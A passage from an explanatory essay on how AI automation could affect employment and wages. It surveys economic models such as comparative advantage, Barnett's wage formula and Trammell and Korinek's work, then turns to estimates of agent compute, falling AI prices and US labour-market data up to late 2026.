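Compute might also stop growing long before it could replace everyone. Thompson and colleagues criticise the original model for taking this growth as given. They note that the performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. If automating a task costs far more than hiring a person, firms have little reason to buy the compute, and the amount of compute in the economy could level off. Better algorithms counteract this limit by achieving more with the same compute. By the estimates they cite, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect on language models as 22,000 times more compute.

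### How people could end up without jobs

In these models, everyone who offers to work at the market wage finds a job, so lower demand for labour reduces pay rather than causing unemployment. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025) models unemployment directly. In its economy, firms and workers take time to find each other and then bargain over pay. Firms occasionally get the chance to replace a worker with AI. The firm first tries to renegotiate the worker's pay, and the worker loses the job if no wage suits both sides. Firms can sell whatever they produce, so these job losses don't depend on demand being satiated.

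AI makes people more productive in this model, and it improves by learning from them. Its capability grows at the rate

μH − δ

where *H* is the share of people with jobs, μ is how fast AI learns from them, and δ is how fast its abilities fail or go out of date. As AI improves, firms get more chances to replace people. Employment falls, AI has fewer people to learn from, and its progress slows. It stops improving when μH = δ. Wang and Wong set μ at 0.632 and δ at 0.462, so employment settles at

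H = 0.462/0.632 = 73%

Before AI, 95% of people in the model have jobs. Employment drops by 11.5 percentage points in the first five years, about half of the total loss. Output per worker eventually rises by 366%, and better AI raises the pay of people who still have jobs. Fewer people could therefore have jobs, but at higher pay, whereas in Restrepo's model all workers have jobs but their pay stops growing.

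With other values, such as much stronger bargaining power for firms, the same economy can end up in either of two very different states. If firms expect working with AI to make people much more productive, they keep their workers and pay them a smaller share of what they produce. AI then has more people to learn from, productivity grows quickly as the firms expected, and employment rises slightly. If firms expect a smaller gain, they replace people, and AI learns more slowly.

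Wang and Wong also find that firms have too little reason to keep workers, because each worker helps improve AI for every firm. A subsidy for jobs at risk would raise welfare by 27% at first and by 52% after two decades.

The 73% figure depends heavily on μ, which has a weak basis. Wang and Wong calculate μ from the "learning rate" used in training AI, taking a typical value of 0.001 and treating it as progress per hour. The learning rate is a setting that engineers choose to control the size of each training step, and it doesn't measure how much AI learns from people at work. At the low end of the range they mention, 0.0001, AI loses abilities faster than it gains them and employment stays at 95%. At the high end, 0.01, the same formula gives long-run employment of about 7%.

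The model also assumes that AI learns only from people who have jobs. This limits job losses, because AI stops improving once it has replaced too many of them. If AI could learn from other AI systems or from its own experience, nothing in the formula would stop employment from falling further.

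## Comparative advantage as a reason for humans to keep working

Even if machines could do every job better than people, firms might not want to use them for every job. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary. He hires a secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals. The deals he would give up are the opportunity cost of his typing. The secretary gives up much less by typing, and so has a comparative advantage in it despite being slower.

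Smith's AI example works in the same way. Suppose a unit of compute can do $1,000 worth of work as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor can do $200 worth. The same compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000, and the human has to do something less useful. The human therefore keeps the job, although the AI is five times better at it.

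The venture capitalist needs a secretary because his time is limited, so the argument holds only if AI is limited in a similar way. Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026 with a clarification, because many readers thought he had promised good jobs however capable AI became. He had said only that such jobs were possible if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. The limit could be a shortage of compute, or rules that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

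Susskind reaches a similar conclusion from models that divide work into tasks. Whether firms automate a task depends on what a machine costs as well as what it can do. Some robots fold laundry better than people, but a human cleaner is far cheaper. Leaving people idle would also waste work they could do. He calls this a "general equilibrium limit" on automation, but warns that it doesn't show how much the remaining work would pay. In his models, machines can push people into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero.

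### How much the human doctor can charge

Smith's example compares the doctor with a whole unit of compute. If hospitals can buy compute in any amount, they need only a fifth of a unit to do the doctor's $200 of work. The doctor therefore can't charge more than the cost of that fifth, the same kind of ceiling as in D'Orlando's and Restrepo's models.

If a unit of compute costs $2,000, the fifth of a unit needed for an appointment costs $400, and the doctor can safely charge $200. If a unit costs $10, the doctor can charge at most $2. The doctor still has a comparative advantage and may still have a job, but at a hundredth of the pay. Smith imagines a society so rich that people readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. For human doctors to charge that much, a unit of compute would have to cost at least $10,000, unless patients insist on seeing a human.

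Smith argues that "no amount of physical abundance" can make comparative advantage irrelevant, even if compute becomes extremely cheap. More AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so its spending bids up the price of AI's best uses. The opportunity cost of using AI as a doctor can then rise even as AI gets cheaper to produce.

This answer works only if spending keeps up with supply, because

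price of a unit = total spending on compute / number of units

The table starts with a million units of compute at $2,000 each. Compute then grows 1,000-fold, and the last three rows show different rates of growth in inflation-adjusted spending.

| | Units of compute | Total spending | Price per unit | Doctor's highest pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 million | $2 billion | $2,000 | $400 |
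| Spending grows 5,000-fold | 1 billion | $10 trillion | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Spending grows 1,000-fold | 1 billion | $2 trillion | $2,000 | $400 |
| Spending grows 5-fold | 1 billion | $10 billion | $10 | $2 |

Compute has an opportunity cost in every row, so Smith is right that comparative advantage still applies, but in the last row that cost is only $10. If demand is finite, total spending has some maximum *S*. With *Q* units of compute, the price per unit is then at most *S/Q*, which falls towards zero as *Q* grows. Smith's answer therefore fails when demand is finite and machine labour is unlimited.

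The price of compute can also fall when demand is unlimited, if the supply of compute grows faster than spending on it. If firms can build as many units of compute as they like for $10 each, they will keep building until the price is close to $10, however much people want.

Smith doubts that firms could build so much compute so cheaply. He cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much, so he concludes that something other than energy must be limiting compute. Rising factory costs are weak evidence that compute will stay expensive, because a factory that costs twice as much can produce more than twice as much computing power. The cost of a calculation fell enormously while factories became more expensive.

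A simple simulation in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* shows how demand can grow a lot without protecting wages. In one scenario, employment is 28% below its baseline by 2030, although AI has raised demand enough to increase wages for more complex work. By 2040, total work done has grown 4.5-fold, and people can no longer compete at simple tasks. Demand hasn't grown enough to keep wages high even in the jobs where people still have an advantage. The numbers depend on the costs the author chose, so they illustrate the problem rather than predict its size.

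### Whether the doctor keeps the job, and what $2 buys

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that comparative advantage does not determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will receive the gains. One reader adds that people will be slow and error-prone compared with AI, so giving them work might create more work for the AI than it saves.

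The cost of supervising people could eliminate their jobs as well as lower their pay. Suppose a doctor's work is worth $2 to a hospital, and checking it takes a tenth of a unit of compute. If a unit costs $10, checking costs $1 and leaves at most $1 for the doctor. If checking takes more than a fifth of a unit, the hospital loses money even if the doctor works for free. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees work only if supervising people costs less than their work is worth.

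A doctor paid $2 an hour isn't necessarily poor, though, because goods would get cheaper too, as in D'Orlando's android example. At the ceiling, an hour's pay buys a fifth of a unit of compute, whatever the price. If compute were all it took to make clothes or medicines, the doctor could buy as many of them at $2 an hour as at $400. But housing and food also need land and energy, so they might not get cheaper as fast as pay falls.

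### Competition for land and energy

Smith thinks the main economic danger is that AI will use so much land and energy that too little is left for people. He explains the decline of working horses the same way. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but keeping them took urban land and human time that people could use more profitably.

Growing demand for AI might not help workers in this competition. Suppose a unit of compute uses as much electricity as a household uses in a day, and electricity is the only thing that limits the amount of compute. Data centres will then pay almost the full price of a unit of compute for that electricity. The doctor earns at most a fifth of that price an hour, so she has to work at least five hours to pay for her household's electricity for a day, whether a unit of compute costs $10 or $10,000. If AI becomes 50 times better than the doctor,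 she has to work at least 50 hours.

If chips are scarce instead, most of the price of compute goes to chip owners, and electricity can stay cheap. Smith's argument therefore depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people.

Markets have sometimes moved essential resources away from the people who lived nearby. Smith notes that farming businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving households short. He also notes that growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He expects most governments to prevent AI from depriving people of resources in this way, either by limiting its use of resources or by taxing its owners.

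American politicians have already proposed limits on AI data centres. The bill described in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) would immediately halt their expansion until the country has rules to deal with AI's harms. Smith favours some limit, though perhaps not such a strict one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Trump administration instead brought technology leaders to Washington to commit to paying for the electricity they use. Even if that keeps households from subsidising data centres, the data centres could still outbid them for electricity.

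Rents could also rise because people have more money to spend on land. In the model from *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the rents on scarce resources if and only if it reduces total spending on automated goods. Suppose a household spends $60 of its $100 income on automated goods, and their price falls by 90%. If the household buys ten times as much, it still spends $60. If it already has nearly enough and buys only twice as much, it spends $12 and has another $48 to offer for a house in a good location. Satiation with machine-made goods could therefore raise rents while lowering the pay of people who compete with machines.

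### Barnett's case that wages could fall below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) accepts that people may always have a comparative advantage in something. But he points out that having a job doesn't guarantee that they can afford food, since anyone can get one by agreeing to work for almost nothing.

His argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

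Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive economy they are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land. The wage is what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b × W^c

AGI that can replace people in every job counts as more labour. The table uses exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for capital and 0.05 for land, and the amount of land stays fixed.

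| Labour | Capital | Technology | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | No change | No change | 40% |
| 10 times | 10 times | No change | 89% |
| 1 million times | 1 million times | No change | 50% |
| 1 million times | 1 million times | 3 times better | 150% |

The first row shows Barnett's short-run worry. AGI is software, so its numbers can grow as fast as firms can make chips, while doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and slow permitting. Wages recover most of their loss once investment catches up, as the second row shows. AGI could help investment catch up by building factories and improving technology.

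In the long run, land prevents wages from fully recovering, and Barnett expects better technology to offset this only until technology reaches its physical limits. He calculates that growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The argument is convincing over 30,000 years but less so over the next century, when 1% growth would multiply productivity by 2.7. In this example, that more than offsets the wage loss from a millionfold increase in labour and capital. For wages to collapse sooner, land would have to matter more than in the table, or AGI would have to multiply much faster than factories and roads.

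AGI also removes the natural lower limit on wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, if pay fell below what people needed to live, some of them starved, and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. AGIs don't need food, so low wages don't reduce their supply in this way. Suppose it costs $1 a day to run an AGI that does one person's work, while a person needs $5 a day to live. Firms will keep adding AGIs as long as each adds more than $1 of output a day, so pay can fall to $1 a day and stay there.

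Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. His estimates also allow for laws that protect jobs and for people who prefer to hire humans. He is more optimistic about living standards, because people could have income from investments, governments or charity.

Machines are normally counted as capital, and more capital raises wages in Barnett's formula, so it is reasonable to ask why AGI should count as labour. A power loom raised a weaver's output because somebody had to operate it. AI will also raise people's output as long as they direct its work, and it may let many more of them run businesses. But if AI can also run the business, classing it as capital doesn't make people more useful.

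### Tabarrok's case from history

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that workers have already faced something like AGI. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities, better transport and global communications have added tens or hundreds of millions of people to each worker's labour market. Many of them were better than the average worker at every job. Yet low-skilled workers' incomes rose a lot, because a highly skilled person who works on an assembly line can't also teach at a university.

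He also notes that workers have received 50% to 60% of income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything people did in 1800. He attributes the apparent decline in their share since the 1990s to statistics that miss benefits such as health insurance. Even if the fall that Hubmer measured is real, it is small compared with the amount of work machines have taken over since 1800.

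This history is good evidence that more competition doesn't necessarily make ordinary workers poorer. But every extra worker also needed food, clothes and a home, so demand grew along with the supply of labour. An AI worker adds to the supply without needing any of these. People also take about 20 years to raise and train, which gives investment and technology time to keep up.

In a follow-up, Tabarrok argues that AI isn't a perfect substitute for people in the way engines were for horses. Two workers are perfect substitutes only if one is better than the other by the same proportion at every task. Suppose a unit of compute costs $10 and can do the work of five doctors but only two hairdressers. A doctor can then charge at most $2 an hour, and a hairdresser $5. Doctors can therefore raise their pay by learning to cut hair, but only to $5 an hour.

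Tabarrok acknowledges that high wages "are not always and everywhere guaranteed". In a comment on the essay, Charles Dillon notes that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished. They too have a comparative advantage in something, but it doesn't ensure that they can afford enough to eat. Competition from machines didn't cause their poverty, so the comparison doesn't show how likely AI is to cause poverty elsewhere.

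### When full automation raises wages

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Philip Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as everyone else, pay returns to its old level once investment has supplied them with tools. If their skills differ, the original workers gain as a group, although some can lose. Trammell's later Forethought essay gives the example of Italians, who earn a small share of the world's income but more than they would if they were the only people in it. He thinks the simplest models imply that wages will rise, though he doesn't rule out a fall to zero.

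A simple case of one of their formulas shows how pay can rise while labour's share collapses:

Y = (√K + √L)²

*K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of workers. The table is for one worker, whose pay equals what one more worker would add to output.

| Machines | Output | Pay | Labour share | Machines needed to replace a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% | 10 |
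| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% | 100 |

Pay rises about fiftyfold because people become harder to replace as machines multiply. If ten machines could always replace a worker, pay would stop rising at 11. So optimists who use this kind of formula have to explain why people would keep getting harder to replace even after machines can do every job. One reason might be that customers want a human.

Pay can fall even if land is plentiful. Suppose diggers driven by people earn their owners 10% a year, and robots that work alone earn 30%. Investors will buy robots instead of replacing worn-out diggers, until the few diggers that remain also earn 30%. Builders then have fewer diggers to work with, so they produce and earn less. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of technology "labor-depleting". In their example, equipment receives a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people,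 and wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots.

Tabarrok expects inventors to find new uses for people as labour becomes cheap compared with machines. But Trammell and Korinek argue that once machines are plentiful and can work alone, inventors usually gain more by improving the machines.

They worry less than Barnett about natural resources in the near future. These resources receive less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But scarce land can still make wages fall when they would otherwise stagnate. If land receives 5% of income and only machines improve, wages fall when machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people, which means above 0.95 on the scale economists use, where 1 is perfect. The formula behind the last table uses 0.5, so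 wages there would keep rising despite the shortage of land.

It is also uncertain where wages would settle if they stopped growing. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, full automation cuts pay by nearly two-thirds. Korinek and Trammell have since pointed out that another formula could fit today's economy equally well but give a different wage after full automation, so current data can't establish how far pay would fall.

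### Conditions for wages to rise, stagnate or fall

| Pay | Conditions that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Rises | People keep getting harder to replace; or technology that helps them improves fast enough; or spending on compute grows faster than the amount of compute, while land and energy stay affordable |
| Stagnates | A fixed amount of compute can replace each worker, investment supplies enough tools for people and machines, and land and energy are plentiful |
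| Falls | Machines multiply faster than the factories and tools they need; or investors move money from workers' tools to robots; or land and energy become scarce and technology doesn't make up for it |
| Falls below subsistence | Pay falls further than the cost of food, housing and energy, and AI can do a person's work for less than the person needs to live |

Comparative advantage in an occupation could shift within a few years. Smith worries that AI might replace doctors while compute is cheap, and that people might be needed again a decade later, when compute has more valuable uses. By then, medical schools might have closed, leaving few human doctors to hire.

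## How much machine labour exists and is expected

The pay of Smith's human doctor depended on how much compute there was and what it cost. Researchers now estimate both. By the end of 2027, there could be enough hardware for the best AI agents to work as many hours as 4% to 20% of the world's workforce. That would be a lot of labour, but not an unlimited amount. However, the capacity to run agents recently grew more than fourfold in a year, while the human workforce grows by about 1% a year.

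### Counting agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, without a person directing each one. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many could run at once on hardware produced from 2025 through 2027. They start with high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips companies can make. From projected shipments of this memory, they work out the number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300, and then calculate

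agents = number of chips × agents per chip

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 million to 171 million agents for the most capable models. An agent can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. The table converts agents to full-time workers and compares them with the roughly 3.6 billion people employed worldwide.

| | Agents at once | Full-time workers with the same hours | Compared with the world's workforce |
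|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, low estimate | 33 million | 140 million | 4% |
| Best models, high estimate | 171 million | 720 million | 20% |
| A cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion | 220% |

The last row uses published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that needs less hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the resulting figure the upper bound.

The high estimate for the best models is five times the low one, partly because AI companies reveal little about how these models work, so outsiders have to guess how many agents a chip can run. The number of agents also depends heavily on how much text each one has to keep in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model. It measures text in tokens, which are words or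 pieces of words. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is more typical of long tasks for agents. If each agent writes 35 tokens a second, that is enough for about 570 million agents in the first case and 14 million in the second.

The figures in the table are also correct only if every chip runs agents all the time, but companies need many chips to train new models and for other purposes. If only a fifth of the chips ran agents, the best models would work as many hours as 28 million to 144 million full-time workers.

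### What the hours leave out

An agent can produce much more or much less in an hour than a person can. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, counts only 6.8 million "digital employees" but estimates that they could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people, because they write so much faster. Agents don't have this advantage when they must click through ordinary office software. In one test of such tasks, the best agent at the time completed 72.7% and people completed 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

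When a person has to check and correct agents' output, the hours the agents work overstate how much labour they replace. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it sets for employees. But a research group's work is probably harder to automate than most office work, so this result doesn't show that agents fall short everywhere.

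Large numbers of agents may also hinder one another. Trammell argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress, because someone or something has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Customer service is easier to divide, since an agent handling one call rarely needs to know about the others. The same number of agents could therefore replace most workers in one occupation but be little use in another.

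### The price of a given level of performance

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. It finds that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and about 5-fold a year after two years.

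This affects pay because an employer can compare a worker's wage with the cost of the cheapest machine that does the job well enough. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $20 an hour and an AI system can do an hour of the same work for $200. If the AI's cost falls 13-fold a year, it drops to about $15 after one year and $1.20 after two. Automating the job could therefore go from costing ten times the bookkeeper's wage to costing less than that wage in a year, even if AI became no more capable.

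The price of the best model doesn't fall in this way, because each new model can cost as much as the last or more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but that much of the progress on difficult tests came from more expensive models. Heavy use of the best models can still cost as much as a worker. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days. In work that only the best models can do, people compete with the price of those models.

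A lower price per token doesn't necessarily make a task cheaper either, because

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If the price per token halves while a model uses twice as many tokens, the customer pays the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured this with about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling.

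| What stays the same | How fast the price falls | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, using the cheapest model | 13-fold a year | Roodman and Bye |
| Test score | 5-fold to 10-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Quality of the model, per token | By about half each year | Zhu |
| The model itself, per token | By about 10% a year | Zhu |
| A completed task | No longer falling | Zhu |

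Zhu estimates that quality-adjusted prices fell about 2-fold a year, far less than the 13-fold found by Roodman and Bye. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu measures price changes across the whole market, where many customers don't switch to the cheapest model. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which tests are included. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed the annual rate by about two-thirds, although it barely changed the ranking of the models.

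Real work also has costs that these tests don't include, such as retries and the time of a person who approves the result. One reader of Roodman and Bye also points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in price. The 13-fold figure is good evidence that machines quickly get cheaper at well-defined problems they can already solve, but it doesn't show that the cost of replacing a whole worker falls as fast.

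### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The capacity to run agents has grown faster. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when agents work on long tasks.

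If capacity kept growing 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year after 2027, agents using today's best models would work as many hours as all the world's employed people combined within about one to three and a half years. Companies will probably use some of the new capacity to run larger models instead, which would mean fewer but more capable agents.

So far, demand seems to be growing even faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number people and companies used was growing about 10-fold. If this continued, the price of using the best models would rise, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. Smith's argument works in roughly this situation, where spending on compute grows faster than its supply. The growth in use is also evidence that demand for machine work is not close to its limit.

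However, the number of tokens is a poor measure of useful work. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. Demand for tokens could therefore grow tenfold while finished work grew much less.

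### What limits supply

Memory and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, seem to be the tightest limits on chip production. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processors. Manufacturers could make more AI processors by making fewer for phones and laptops. But AI already uses nearly all of the memory and packaging, so manufacturers have to build new factories to supply more. Agents add to the shortage because they keep so much text in memory.

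Electricity is a less immediate limit worldwide, although it can delay individual data centres. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reports that all the AI chips sold by then need more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. This is only about 0.3% of the world's average electricity use. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centres are now approaching 1 gigawatt each, enough for roughly a million American homes.

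But a small share can soon become large at the rate AI companies have been growing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's data centres tripled their power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. If all AI data centres together tripled their power use every year, they would need more than the world's current electricity supply within six years. More efficient chips can postpone this limit by doing more work with the same power, but can't remove it if the number of agents keeps multiplying.

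Money could run out sooner. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres and their equipment had doubled from 0.7% of American GDP to 1.4% by the first quarter of 2026. Five more doublings would take it to 45%, which is hardly possible. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Investors will keep paying for data centres only if they expect customers to buy the output. Li and Bye calculate that if AI companies sold just 20% of the projected compute at current prices, they would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading companies' revenue kept growing 5-fold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell the same compute for $1 trillion, they would have to cut prices by 62% to 81%. Cheaper agents would compete with more workers, but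 lower revenue would also discourage companies from building more data centres. Limited demand could therefore slow the growth of machine labour long before a shortage of land or energy did.

These agents can work only through computers. To clean a hotel room or repair a roof, they would also need robots, and there are far fewer of those. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Even if each did the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed, they would replace only about 14 million workers, or 0.4% of the world's workforce. Most of these robots stay in one place and repeat a few movements, so they couldn't do most other physical jobs.

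The number of industrial robots grew by about 9% in 2024, much more slowly than the number of agents. Epoch AI has studied how fast companies could expand robot production and which components would run out first. The study mostly leaves out robots helping to build more robots, which Epoch AI expects to become crucial later. Until then, machine labour is much closer to unlimited in office work than in physical work. This resembles the stage in Bara's example when machines have taken over mental work but people still do the physical work, and labour keeps half of all income.

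### When researchers expect full automation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. They combined the answers to each question into a single forecast.

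| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The 69-year gap between the two answers shows how much the wording mattered and makes it hard to put much trust in either date. The forecast for occupations also moved by 48 years in little more than a year, so researchers' expectations can change quickly. The researchers answered this survey almost a year before the first reasoning models came out, and before agents could reliably do hours of work on their own.

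The questions were about what machines could do, not when employers would use them. The researchers who answered were told to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. Full automation in this sense could arrive while many people still had jobs, either because firms were slow to change or because customers wanted a person.

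## Jobs and wages since generative AI arrived

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later, unemployment in the United States is 4.0%, and national data show no sign that AI has reduced total employment. Young people seem to be having a harder time getting the kinds of office job that AI can partly do, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

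### The American labour market in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its November figures on 4 December 2026. The table uses those figures as reported in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| People working or looking for work, as a share of those aged 16 and over | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Average hourly earnings | $37.00 | $38.10 |
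| Growth in earnings over the previous 12 months | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Unemployment can fall because people find jobs or because they stop looking. Over this year the unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point, but the share of people with a job also fell, from about 59.7% to 59.3%, probably in large part because of retirement. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, notes that employment among people of prime working age is still close to its record high.

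Job growth has been weak, but that is poor evidence that AI is destroying jobs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). They have added an average of 71,000 a month so far in 2026. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that even 47,000 a month, the average for the last three months, is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration is close to zero. In January, AEI's *The AI Jobs ‘Bloodbath’ That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026) cited a Moody's analysis that attributed the slowdown to immigration limits, government budget cuts, tariffs and business uncertainty.

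Low unemployment is also weaker evidence of a healthy job market than usual, because a shrinking supply of workers can hide falling demand for them. Growth in hourly earnings slowed from 3.9% to 3.0%, before adjusting for inflation. If only the supply of workers had shrunk, pay would probably have risen faster as employers competed harder for them, so demand has probably weakened too.

### A million new jobs

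The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026) gives an estimate of about one million American jobs created by AI, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023.

Most of the million jobs are in two groups. Since 2023, employment in five industries that build and equip data centres has grown by about 320,000 more than trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Since 2022, employment in the professions closest to AI, such as software development, engineering and data science, has grown by about 730,000 more than it would have if it had matched the growth rate for all professionals. Building and equipping data centres therefore accounts for about three in ten of these jobs.

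Both counts use the same calculation:

jobs above trend = starting employment × (growth in the chosen group − growth in the comparison group)

Suppose 5 million people work in professions close to AI and their number grows by 15%, while professional employment as a whole grows by 5%. The formula gives 500,000 jobs above trend. But if overall growth would have been 8% had AI not slowed hiring in other professions, the formula should have given 350,000. The slower hiring elsewhere would have added 150,000 to the number of jobs AI seemed to create. Comparisons between towns with and without robots can mislead for the same reason.

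Other ways of counting give similar totals. The Burning Glass Institute, a research group, searched career histories for jobs that would not exist without AI and found about a million. LinkedIn counted roughly 640,000 new AI-specific jobs and nearly half a million data-centre jobs between 2023 and 2025. These counts avoid the problem with trends, but some people who now call themselves AI engineers would otherwise have had ordinary programming jobs.

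The 200,000 layoffs are a poor measure of the jobs lost to AI. Companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, which would make the figure too high. It also leaves out the jobs employers decided not to fill, and several studies suggest this is the main way AI reduces employment. The Economist thinks the new jobs more than offset weaker hiring in many back-office roles. That seems likely, but it is harder to show than the comparison with layoffs implies.

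The construction jobs exist because machines can't yet wire a data centre. When the economist Donald Leavens asked the chief executive of a transformer factory what help she needed most, she asked if he could run one of the production lines. Average hourly earnings in electrical-equipment manufacturing rose by more than 13% in the year to June. Because workers are so scarce, some of the electricians must have come from other building projects, so not all 320,000 jobs add to total employment.

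These jobs also depend on how much companies spend. Spending on AI equipment, buildings and power is about $500 billion a year higher than in 2022. The industries that build data centres would stop adding jobs if this spending levelled off and would lose jobs if it fell, but the chips already installed would keep running.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most closely watched evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used these records to follow employment month by month. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, roughly the share of tasks that AI could help people do much faster.

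The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) applies their method to 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations ADP could identify. The table shows how fast employment has grown each year since then.

| | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
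| Workers aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

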